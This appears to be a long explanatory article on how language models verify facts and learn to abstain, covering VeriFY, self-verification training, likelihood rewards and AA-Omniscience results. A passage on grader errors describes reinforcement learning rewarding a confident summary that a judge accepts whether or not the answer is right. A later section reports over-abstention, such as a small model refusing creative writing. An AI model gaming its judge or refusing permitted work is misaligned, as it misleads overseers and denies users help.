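Test scores can make the gap look larger than it is. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but only one time in 365 on a question about someone's birthday. If 90% of the proposed answers are right, a model that always answers "yes" scores 90% without checking anything. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score a model would get by always giving the more common verdict.

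### Facts that a model can recognise but not produce

Davidson and colleagues studied how the factual gap develops by inventing 150 facts, one of which was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact, then tested whether the models could state the fact, confirm it and reject a false version. Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. For part of the training, a model could verify well above chance while almost never giving the right answer. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so it did not show when the gap opened or closed.

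When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Next, they took a model that had learned one answer and trained it on sentences with a new one. The model gave the new answer when asked directly, but when asked to verify, it accepted both. The new sentences did not include any statement that the old answer was wrong. Real news is often similar, since a report that a company has a new chief executive may never mention the old one.

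These experiments added facts by fine-tuning on short, clear sentences, which is not how models usually learn facts. But commercial models showed a similar pattern with basketball scores, share prices and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could neither state nor verify the most obscure figures, could verify but not state those with moderate coverage, and could do both for the best-known ones. Raising the models' reasoning effort did not close the gap between verifying and stating.

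For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. Suppose two friends disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model checks each claim separately, it will accept only the right one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

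How much an accepted answer can be trusted also depends on how many of the proposed answers are right. With the same acceptance rates, 87% of accepted scores would be correct if half the proposed scores were correct, but only 26% would be if one in twenty were. A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject than altered scores, because it already assigned them enough probability to generate them.

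Smaller versions of the commercial models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones. The smallest, GPT 5.4 Nano, declined to answer most direct questions about less-covered events but did not decline to verify claims about them. A model trained to say "I don't know" to one form of question may therefore still guess when a user rephrases the question as a claim to confirm.

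### VeriFY, step by step

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, teach models to check their own factual answers with a method called VeriFY. It builds a written record of a check for each training question. With an invented example, the steps are:

1. The model answers the question. Asked for the capital of Australia, it says "Sydney".
2. A larger model writes a probing question based on that answer, for example by rephrasing the original or offering alternatives. Here it might ask which city houses Australia's federal parliament.
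3. The first model answers the probing question without seeing its earlier answer. It says "Canberra".
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the probing question and its answer in view. It says "Canberra".
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the record ends with the answer, and if not, with an abstention.

In this example, the model abstains even though it has just found the right answer. The method treats the disagreement as a sign of doubt, without determining which answer is better.

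The researchers keep a record only if the judgement was agreement with a right first answer or disagreement with a wrong one. They then fine-tune the model on these records. After training, the model writes every step itself, including the probing question and the judgement, without a larger model.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the record above would raise the probability of "Sydney" as the answer to the original question, because cross-entropy raises the probability of every token it covers. VeriFY therefore leaves wrong answers out of the loss:

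L = −Σ ln p(token | everything before it), over all tokens outside the wrong answers

The wrong answers stay in the input, so the model still learns to write a probing question and a judgement after a mistake. The only answers left in the loss are ones the model could already give, which also avoids training it on unfamiliar facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that such training is harmful.

The table gives the percentages of TriviaQA questions that eight models got right and wrong; the models declined to answer the rest. The middle column shows results for a simpler kind of fine-tuning, which teaches a model to abstain on questions it had answered wrongly.

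| Model | Before: right / wrong | Fine-tuning on abstentions | VeriFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 58.5 / 40.8 | 46.6 / 13.2 | 54.4 / 17.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 55.5 / 40.5 | 33.5 / 5.7 | 50.0 / 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 63.5 / 21.4 | 54.3 / 11.4 | 62.3 / 12.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 57.1 / 42.8 | 41.1 / 8.1 | 52.5 / 14.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 52.9 / 7.9 | 60.9 / 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 70.2 / 9.5 | 75.0 / 10.1 |
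| Gemma 2, 9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 64.3 / 6.9 | 74.3 / 9.7 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76.8 / 23.1 | 62.4 / 6.4 | 72.0 / 8.8 |

VeriFY's effect shows no clear trend with model size. It reduced wrong answers by 56–70% in the Gemma and Qwen models, but by only 42% and 32% in the two Llama models, which had made fewer errors to begin with. The 8-billion-parameter Llama lost one right answer for every wrong answer it avoided.

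VeriFY always kept more right answers than fine-tuning on abstentions, but it also made more errors. For the three smallest Gemma and Qwen models, fine-tuning on abstentions is better once the penalty for an error reaches about two points. For the other five models, the penalty has to reach between 3.6 and 8 points. Larger models can also get much of the benefit from an older method, which samples several answers and abstains if they disagree. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma got 74.0% right and 11.3% wrong with this method, though it had to answer each question several times.

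When Altinisik and colleagues left the wrong answers out of the loss instead of keeping them in, three of the eight models gave more right final answers and fewer wrong ones. The other five gave more of both. Training on the wrong answers had probably taught these five to write a wrong first answer and then reject it, which leads to more abstention. For them, leaving the wrong answers out gives a better score only if the penalty for an error is less than about 1.1 to 1.8 points, depending on the model.

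The researchers also trained models on records made by other models, which the main experiments with "I don't know" labels did not do. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma declined only 1.5% of questions when trained on records from a Qwen model, compared with 17% when trained on records from a smaller Gemma. If models learned only which questions are hard for everyone, the Qwen records should have worked better. The result suggests that the method relies on uncertainty specific to the model or its close relatives.

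What the models learned on TriviaQA only partly carried over to other tests. On HotpotQA, where questions combine several facts, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma was right on 44% of the questions it answered before training and 56% after. The trained model still answered about four-fifths of the questions it had originally got right.

The same institute in Qatar has used VeriFY's records and its loss in a 27-billion-parameter Arabic and English model, which Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fanar 2.0*. On the hallucination part of a safety test, that model scored 59.5, compared with 58.3 for Google's chat version of the Gemma model it started from. The two models' later training differed in so many ways that the self-checks may not have contributed to the gap.

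### Training on checking alone

Training a model to check solutions to math problems can also make it better at solving them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen 2.5 models by reinforcement learning without rewarding them for solutions. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem, and a program graded them against the reference answer. The model then judged solutions from this set, half right and half wrong, and earned a reward when its verdict matched the program's.

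The table compares these models with copies that were trained with ordinary RLVR on the same problems. The figures are average accuracies on six mathematics tests, with the average number of tokens per solution in brackets.

| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to check | Alternating between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% (1,604) | 21.7% (1,227) | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% (3,273) | 29.5% (1,936) | 29.4% |
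| 7 billion | 38.9% (4,458) | 38.4% (1,152) | 40.3% |

Models trained to check solutions solved problems as well as models trained to solve them, and their solutions were much shorter. Training to solve did not make models as good at checking. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model correctly judged 60% of solutions written by another model, compared with 55% after training to solve and 66% after training to check.

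Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to the model noticing its errors sooner. To support this, they gave models partly written solutions with mistakes inserted, and the model trained to check recovered most often. The shorter solutions may also have a simpler cause. Judging a solution often means working through the problem, so training to check may also give the model practice at solving.

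Matching RLVR is a weaker result if RLVR itself achieved little. For the smallest model, a majority vote over many solutions got 52.2% of the MATH-500 problems right before any training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check. The averages also obscure some cases where training to check did worse. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% after training to check and 18.1% after training to solve. The method still needs the same reference answers as RLVR, because they determine which verdicts earn a reward.

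### When the check repeats the mistake

A self-check takes extra computation, so it should at least indicate correctness better than the confidence a model's own probabilities already provide. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared the two measures on multiple-choice questions. The model picked the option with the highest average log-probability per token. Phalod then showed the model its choice, asked whether the choice was true or false, and used the probability the model assigned to "True" as the self-check's confidence.

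The table shows how often each signal gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one, so 50% is chance. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Each cell lists the results for average likelihood, total likelihood and the self-check, in that order.

| Model | ARC-Challenge (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
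|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 55.5 / 75.3 / 88.6 | 59.3 / 74.2 / 66.7 |
| Phi-2 | 54.7 / 69.3 / 75.9 | 59.0 / 65.9 / 60.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 55.7 / 69.3 / 76.5 | 61.1 / 63.4 / 54.8 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 48.4 / 53.7 / 52.5 | 56.2 / 50.3 / 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8B | 51.1 / 53.3 / 46.3 | 61.4 / 57.8 / 49.4 |

On the science questions, the self-check was clearly better than average likelihood for three of the five models. On TruthfulQA, total likelihood did better than the self-check for every model, and TinyLlama usually assigned higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Rewording the prompt raised the smaller Qwen's TruthfulQA score from 54.8% to 62.0%, so the score depended on the wording as well as on the model's knowledge.

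The difference is large for a developer who can tolerate an error rate of 10%. On ARC-Challenge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen could answer 46% of questions within that limit using the self-check, and 33% using total likelihood. On TruthfulQA the figures were 0.3% and 12%. (Total likelihood sometimes picks a different option, so the signals were not always judging the same answers.)

The study has one author and covers small models on two tests that differ in several ways. Phalod suggests, but does not claim to have shown, that a model can detect a mistake in its reasoning more easily than a fluent false statement it has learned. This would be expected if the same network produces both the answer and the check. When a model gives Sydney as Australia's capital because its training text often did, the same text makes "yes" a likely reply to "Is Sydney the capital?"

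A check therefore helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its check accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. The model then gives 76 right answers and 2 wrong ones, an error rate of under 3%. If ten of the 20 wrong answers are popular misconceptions that the check always accepts, and it still rejects 90% of the other ten, the model gives 76 right answers and 11 wrong ones, an error rate of almost 13%. Running the check again would not remove those ten.

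VeriFY has the same weakness. The researchers discard any record in which a wrong answer passes the check, so the model gets no practice on the mistakes it makes consistently. Having a model answer twice and abstain when its answers differ, as in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, also misses these mistakes.

Checking answers with a model from another company helps, though its errors are not fully independent either. Davidson and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 were each over 90% accurate on share prices, but failed together more than twice as often as expected by chance. If each failed on 10% of questions, both would fail on 1% by chance, but on more than 2% at the observed rate. The second model would still have been right in many cases where the first was wrong.

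### Tests, reference answers and proof checkers

An outside verifier does not share the model's beliefs, but each kind establishes something narrower than "this answer is correct".

A proof checker confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the stated assumptions, so a persuasive style can't get an invalid proof accepted. But someone has to translate the question into formal language, and a correct proof of a mistranslated statement doesn't answer the original question. If the translation contains contradictory assumptions, any statement follows from them, and the checker will accept a proof of it.

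Software tests show that a program works on the inputs tested. A sorting function could pass three tests by storing the three expected results. More varied tests make this harder, but no finite set of tests covers every input.

Comparing an answer with a reference checks only the final result, so a model can earn the reward with faulty reasoning. A simple comparison may also reject "one half" when the reference is "0.5". Tests and proof checkers can still filter answers after training, but the new questions that users ask have no reference answers, so a model trained with them has to rely on what it learned.

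### How a grader's errors enter training

If a grader's errors are random, training can still go in the right direction. Suppose it accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected pass rate of

b + p(a − b)

Suppose a grader rewards a correct answer with probability a and a wrong answer with probability b. As long as a is larger than b, a model still gets more reward on average when it is more likely to be right. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, improving raises the average reward by 80% as much as it would with a perfect grader, so the model learns more slowly but is still trained toward correct answers.

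Random errors do more damage when the reward is meant to teach abstention. If t is the intended confidence threshold, the model now does best by answering only when

p > (t − b) / (a − b)

| Grader | Effective threshold when t = 50% | When t = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50% | 90% |
| Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 44% | 89% |
| Rejects 10% of right answers | 56% | 100% |
| Rejects 60% of right answers | never answer | never answer |

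With a strict threshold, a grader that rejects one right answer in ten removes any incentive to answer unless the model is certain. The last row probably explains why the TruthRL model declined to answer almost every question when a text-matching rule graded its answers. If the rule rejected most right answers, the model would earn the most reward on average by declining.

Systematic errors by the judge can change what the model learns to do. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems honestly, but the judge accepts 90% of answers that come with a certain kind of confident summary, whether or not they are right. Reinforcement learning will favour the summary because it is rewarded more than twice as often. More samples make this worse, since the model is more likely to produce such a summary and each success reinforces it. Reward keeps rising throughout, so developers need a separate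 set of carefully marked answers to notice the problem.

### Rewarding the likelihood of the reference answer

A pass-or-fail reward gives no credit for getting closer. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, studied a reward that does. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is

ln p(reference answer | question, reasoning)

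The model doesn't need to generate an answer during training, and nobody has to build a verifier, because the program only computes the probability of the reference answer given the reasoning. RLP does something similar, but its target is the next token of ordinary text instead of a supplied answer.

The logarithm matters when the model is sometimes confidently wrong. Suppose one way of reasoning always gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, while another gives it 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half. Both average 0.5, so they would produce the right answer equally often. But their average log-probabilities are −0.69 and −2.31, so the first earns a much higher logarithmic reward.

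Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that, on math problems with short answers, the logarithmic reward produced success rates similar to or better than those from pass-or-fail rewards, and much lower perplexity on the reference answers. Rewarding the plain probability produced about the same accuracy but much worse perplexity.

In the experiments, pass-or-fail and plain-probability rewards both failed on long answers, while the logarithmic reward did about as well as supervised fine-tuning. If a model gives each token of a 200-token reference answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Raising each token's probability to 0.91 makes the answer nine times as likely, but the plain probability rises by only about 6 in a billion, which is too little to learn from. The log-probability rises from −21.1 to −18.9.

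On every task, the model's reasoning became shorter early in training. Its length later recovered on short mathematics answers but stayed very short on long answers, so there the model was in effect learning to write the reference answer directly. Rewards for longer reasoning kept it from shrinking but lowered performance. One possible reason is that much of a long answer's probability depends on its wording, which thinking about the question does little to predict.

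### Maximising the likelihood of success

A training objective can also use the logarithm of p, the probability that a verifier accepts the model's answer to a question, whatever words the answer uses. Ordinary RLVR maximises the average of p over all questions. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose maximising the average of ln p instead.

Maximizing ln p instead of p, where p is the probability of a correct answer, gives more weight to hard questions because the slope of ln p is 1/p. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.01 to the RLVR objective, and so does raising it from 0.01 to 0.02. Under the logarithm, the first change adds 0.02 and the second adds 0.69. The same factor of 1/p, applied here to complete answers, appeared in the token-level account of cross-entropy, where it kept unlikely tokens from disappearing.

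Nobody can compute p exactly, since that would mean adding up every acceptable answer and every line of reasoning that leads to one. But the logarithm is equal to a series,

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

in which (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. RLVR works on the first term only. Tajwar and colleagues prove that a small change to the algorithm covers as many terms as there are samples. Ordinary training adds up the updates from successful attempts and divides by the number of attempts. Theirs divides by the number of successes. A single success in eight attempts therefore counts eight times as much as before, while each of four successes counts twice as much. More samples bring the objective itself closer to the logarithm, as well as making the estimate less noisy.

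They tested this on image classification, where exact cross-entropy training is possible and can serve as a standard for comparison. Ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress even with 1,024 guesses per image, because the network was so rarely right at the start. With enough guesses, the new method closely matched cross-entropy training. On mathematical reasoning, they report that models trained this way used repeated attempts up to 20 times more efficiently than models trained with GRPO, given a perfect verifier. The model still learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails, so the method depends on how many questions the base model can already answer correctly in at least one attempt.

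These objectives differ in which event they make more probable:

| Objective | Event that training makes more probable | Uses the logarithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | The next token is the one in the corpus | Yes |
| Log-likelihood reward | The answer is the reference, word for word | Yes |
| RLVR | The verifier accepts the answer | No |
| Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning | The verifier accepts the answer | Yes |

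In the Sydney example, next-token prediction gives Canberra a probability of only 0.3. If a verifier accepts only Canberra, the logarithm of the success probability is highest when Canberra gets a probability of 1. Both objectives use a logarithm, so next-token prediction must favour common errors because it trains the model to match existing text rather than to give correct answers.

Neither likelihood objective rewards abstaining. If a model always declines a question, its probability of success on that question is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity, so in principle declining is the worst option. A developer who wants a model to abstain still has to assign abstentions a separate value.

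### Questions that no verifier can settle

No program can confirm that a history essay is sound or that career advice is good. A reference answer doesn't solve this, because a different essay might be just as good and would get no credit. On current evidence, rewarding a model for the likelihood it assigns to a long reference answer adds little over training it to imitate that answer.

Developers could reward a model for being confident or for giving consistent answers, neither of which requires knowing the correct answers. But a model that consistently repeats a popular mistake would earn the full reward for consistency. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite earlier results that rewards of this kind can only make a model favor some of the answers its base model could already produce, and often lead to answers that exploit the reward or all look alike.

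A judge model can compare essays. Models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own, and this aesthetic gap gives some reason to expect useful verdicts. But developers have no objective standard for measuring the judge's errors, so they can't estimate a and b as they could for a mathematics grader.

Part of an open-ended answer can usually be checked. A program can compare the dates and quotations in a history essay with sources, and the model can learn to leave out or mark the doubtful ones, as in HALT. Human readers or a judge model still have to decide whether those facts support the essay's argument, and a model trained to get high ratings from them may learn to make a weak argument sound convincing.

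## How well abstention holds up in current models

Researchers have mostly used open models with at most 70 billion parameters to test ways of teaching abstention. Developers of the largest commercial models disclose little about how they train them to abstain, so the best evidence comes from testing the finished models. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has run one such test, AA-Omniscience, since November 2025. On its short factual questions, the best models now abstain far more selectively than the best did a year ago.

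### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the benchmark, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept the ones that were hard for leading models. The models have no search tool and are prompted to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

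Another model then sorts each reply into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in those four groups, the three main measures are

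net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an error, and gives zero for abstaining, so a model gains on average by answering when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it fails to answer correctly. Correct answers are left out so that models with different amounts of knowledge can be compared, so the rate is not the chance that any given answer is false. For example, a model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 9 wrong and declines 1 has a hallucination rate of 90%. A second model that gets 20 right, gets 24 wrong and declines 56 has a rate of 30%, although it makes more than twice as many errors.

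Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* claimed that OpenAI's model gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one, apparently by skipping this step and dividing the hallucination rate (86%) directly by the accuracy (57%). The correct figure is about 0.65.

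On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. But a low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence that a model is useful. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the benchmark's page, at 1%, but it is a very small model and ranked far from the top for accuracy.

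### Results from November 2025 to late 2026

The table shows results from the original version of the test. The hallucination rates and net scores are mostly published figures, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from them.

| Model, and when tested | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partly right (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | −10 |
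| Claude Opus 4.1, November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 46 | 20 | 34 | 36 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, spring 2026 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 50 | 33 |

GPT-5.5 combined record accuracy with a very high hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model*, 2026). Per 100 questions, Opus 4.7 gave about 11 fewer right answers than GPT-5.5 and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Opus 4.7 was therefore the better choice if a wrong answer did more than about two-thirds as much harm as a right answer did good.

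Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as accurate as GPT-5.5 and made 15 fewer errors per 100 questions, which shows that a model can know about as much as GPT-5.5 without making as many errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, so it got about 40% of all questions wrong. Google therefore seems to have changed mainly when the model answers, and much less what it knows.

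OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, lowered the hallucination rate from Sol's 92% to 51% and raised accuracy by 4 points. Both hallucination rates are for maximum reasoning effort. At two lower settings, Astra's net scores were 44 and 43. If its score at maximum effort was similar, Astra got about 62% of questions right and 19% wrong, while Sol got about 58% right and 39% wrong.

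Anthropic's models show how the hallucination rate can mislead. The rate roughly doubled, from 36% to 73%, between Opus 4.7 in April and Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Yet the share of wrong answers rose only from 20% to 24%, while right answers rose from 46% to 67%. The rate's denominator is the number of questions a model did not answer correctly, and it shrank because Fable 5.1 correctly answered many questions that Opus 4.7 had declined.

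In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version that leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and the table compares it with Carbon. Some of the table's figures are calculated from the published ones and rounded.

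| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right (%) | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong (%) | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partly right (%) | 37 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate (%) | 11 | 69 |
| Score at L = 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score at L = 3 | 45 | 2 |

The best net score a year earlier was 4.8, on an easier set of questions. Comparisons over time are approximate, partly because Artificial Analysis (2026) also updated the grading in August. But changes in grading are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

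### How the results count in a wider ranking

Kalai and colleagues argued that a few hallucination tests would have little effect while the main benchmarks rewarded guessing. AA-Omniscience has some influence on a main ranking because it is one of the nine tests averaged in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. An earlier version weighted the two equally.

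This formula can lower a model's index when the model gives one more right answer and no more wrong ones. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 correctly answered one that it now declines, and nothing else changed. Its accuracy would rise by one point, which adds 0.10 to the index. But its 22 wrong answers would now be a share of 31 questions instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise by about 2.2 points, which subtracts 0.11. The index would therefore fall slightly. The net score doesn't have this problem, because its denominator is always the full number of questions.

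Five other tests, which make up half of the index, score a declined task as zero, the same as a failed one. They cover programming, science, long documents and expert-level questions. A developer who wants to rank high on the index therefore has some reason to reduce wrong answers to factual questions, but little reason to train a model to decline tasks it is likely to fail.

### What OpenAI reports about its own models

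OpenAI's own figures for factual errors are much lower. Its launch page for GPT-6 Astra listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI later changed these figures to 2% and 9.4%, then changed them back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and that its corrections were meant to give the best estimate.

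Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card, the technical document published with the model, gives barely any detail about this test and omits even the number of questions. That number matters for judging the change from 4.2% to 2%. With 500 questions, chance alone could move a 4.2% result by nearly two points in either direction, compared with only about half a point with 5,000 questions.

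OpenAI's 4.2% and Artificial Analysis' 51% are compatible, since the two tests use different questions and may define the rate differently. Astra made fewer factual errors than Sol on both. But without a description of OpenAI's test, users can't infer from its figure how often Astra will be wrong on their own questions, or how often it declined to answer to reach that rate. Anthropic's net score for Claude Opus 4.6 is also self-reported, but the penalty for an error is at least clear.

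### Questions that have no definite answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a known answer, so a model should abstain only if it doesn't know the answer. People also ask questions that nobody could answer definitively. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 datasets that include such questions. The examples below are invented.

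| Why a definite answer would be wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Is there life elsewhere in our galaxy? |
| The question leaves out something essential | How long is the drive to the airport? |
| It assumes something false | When did Sydney stop being Australia's capital? |
| It depends on opinion | Which Beethoven symphony is the best? |
| The model's information may be out of date | Who is the world chess champion now? |

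Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, as refusing to give a definitive answer, because "I don't know" is often not the most helpful response. A good reply would ask where a drive starts if the question leaves that out, or explain that Sydney was never Australia's capital if the question assumes it was.

"AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions" reports that larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and that training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training focuses on. This is consistent with the effect of right-or-wrong rewards, which can make abstaining less likely but never more likely.

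*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally detect whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, developers may only need to train models to abstain when they detect an unsolvable problem. That should be easier than also teaching them to detect one, and it would help explain why adding a small share of unanswerable problems to the training data raised refusal rates so much in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.

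Both studies date from 2025, so they do not cover the models of late 2026. The AA-Omniscience results show that strong reasoning and frequent abstention are now compatible, since Astra's hallucination rate fell to 51% at its maximum reasoning effort. But those results concern missing knowledge, not missing details in the question. A model could learn to decline an obscure question about contract law and still invent a starting point when asked about a drive to the airport without being given one.

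### Right answers lost to caution

AA-Omniscience doesn't measure over-abstention, because it gives a declined question zero points whether or not the model would have answered it correctly. To measure over-abstention, researchers have to ask the same questions again and require an answer. When Kalai and colleagues encouraged GPT-5-mini to guess, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, so it had lost few right answers by abstaining.

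A similar test of Gemini 4 Carbon would help explain the accuracy gap between it and Fable 5.1. Carbon declined or only partly answered about 37% of questions. If it could get a fifth of those right by guessing, its accuracy would rise from 59% to 66%, close to Fable's 68%, but its share of wrong answers would rise from 5% to 34%. Most of the gap would then reflect how willing each model is to guess. If Carbon could get hardly any of those questions right, the gap would reflect a difference in knowledge.

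Comparing successive models gives some indirect evidence of how many right answers are lost to abstention. Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer errors than its predecessor with almost the same accuracy, and Astra was more accurate than Sol. This looks better than most of the training experiments, in which models gave up several right answers per 100 questions to avoid errors. But new models may also know more than old ones, which can hide the right answers lost to caution. If Astra had fully answered the roughly 19% of questions it left unanswered or only partly answered, and had gotten one in ten right, its accuracy would have been about two points higher.

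The test also can't show whether a cautious model declines easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, because it excludes questions that most leading models could answer. Needless refusals do happen. For example, Becker and colleagues' small model declined creative writing tasks. Fully measuring over-abstention in commercial models would require testing them on ordinary requests as well as hard questions.

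### Long answers and work with tools

AA-Omniscience asks for short answers such as names, dates and numbers, so a good score doesn't show that a model will leave doubtful claims out of a long report. Earlier training experiments give mixed evidence on whether abstention carries over to other tasks. A Llama model trained on factual questions with TruthRL rarely declined to answer school arithmetic problems, while the same model trained with R-Tuning declined nearly all of them.

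Artificial Analysis has a separate test of long legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, in which a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. A memo with 40 independent claims, each 99% likely to be right, has a 67% chance of containing no errors. At 95% per claim, the chance falls to 13%. The scoring rule therefore strongly favors leaving out doubtful claims that the task doesn't require. But the document must also meet every item on a marking scheme, so leaving out a required claim fails the task, just as getting it wrong would.

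In tasks with tools, a model can abstain from an action. In AutomationBench-AA, models carry out office work in simulated business software. They earn credit for each objective completed, but get zero for the whole task if they break something they should have left unchanged. Suppose an agent has completed four of five objectives, for a score of 80%, and the last step will either succeed or do forbidden damage. Trying it raises the expected score only if the chance of success is above 80%. With three of five complete, the threshold for trying the fourth is 75%, so the score rewards more caution as the agent completes more objectives.

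Detecting gaps in a model's knowledge can also help determine when to search for an answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates may suit systems that can search, even if the models have relatively little knowledge. In their original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, and declined or partly answered the other 62%. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and 49% incorrectly, and declined or partly answered 12%. If a program searched the web for every question a model had not fully answered, and found the right answer 90% of the time, Haiku would reach about 72% accuracy and GPT-5 about 49%, because GPT-5's many wrong answers would not trigger a search.

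This calculation is hypothetical. It assumes that a model that declines a question when it has no tools will search when it has them, which AA-Omniscience does not test. A program could also search for every question if the extra time and cost didn't matter.

### Letting users set the threshold

No single level of caution suits everyone. By the October figures, Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better otherwise. Users can therefore adjust the level of caution by switching models, but only crudely, and the models also differ in price and other abilities. A model that gave a reliable confidence estimate with every answer would let each user or application set its own threshold for accepting one.

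The main obstacle is getting models to state their confidence accurately. Earlier models were overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, so their stated confidence alone was not enough to set a good threshold for abstaining. Artificial Analysis now asks models for a confidence score with every answer on a revised version of that exam, but its methodology lists only the share of correct answers as a reported result. Publishing how often answers were correct at each confidence level would show users whether they could rely on the scores.

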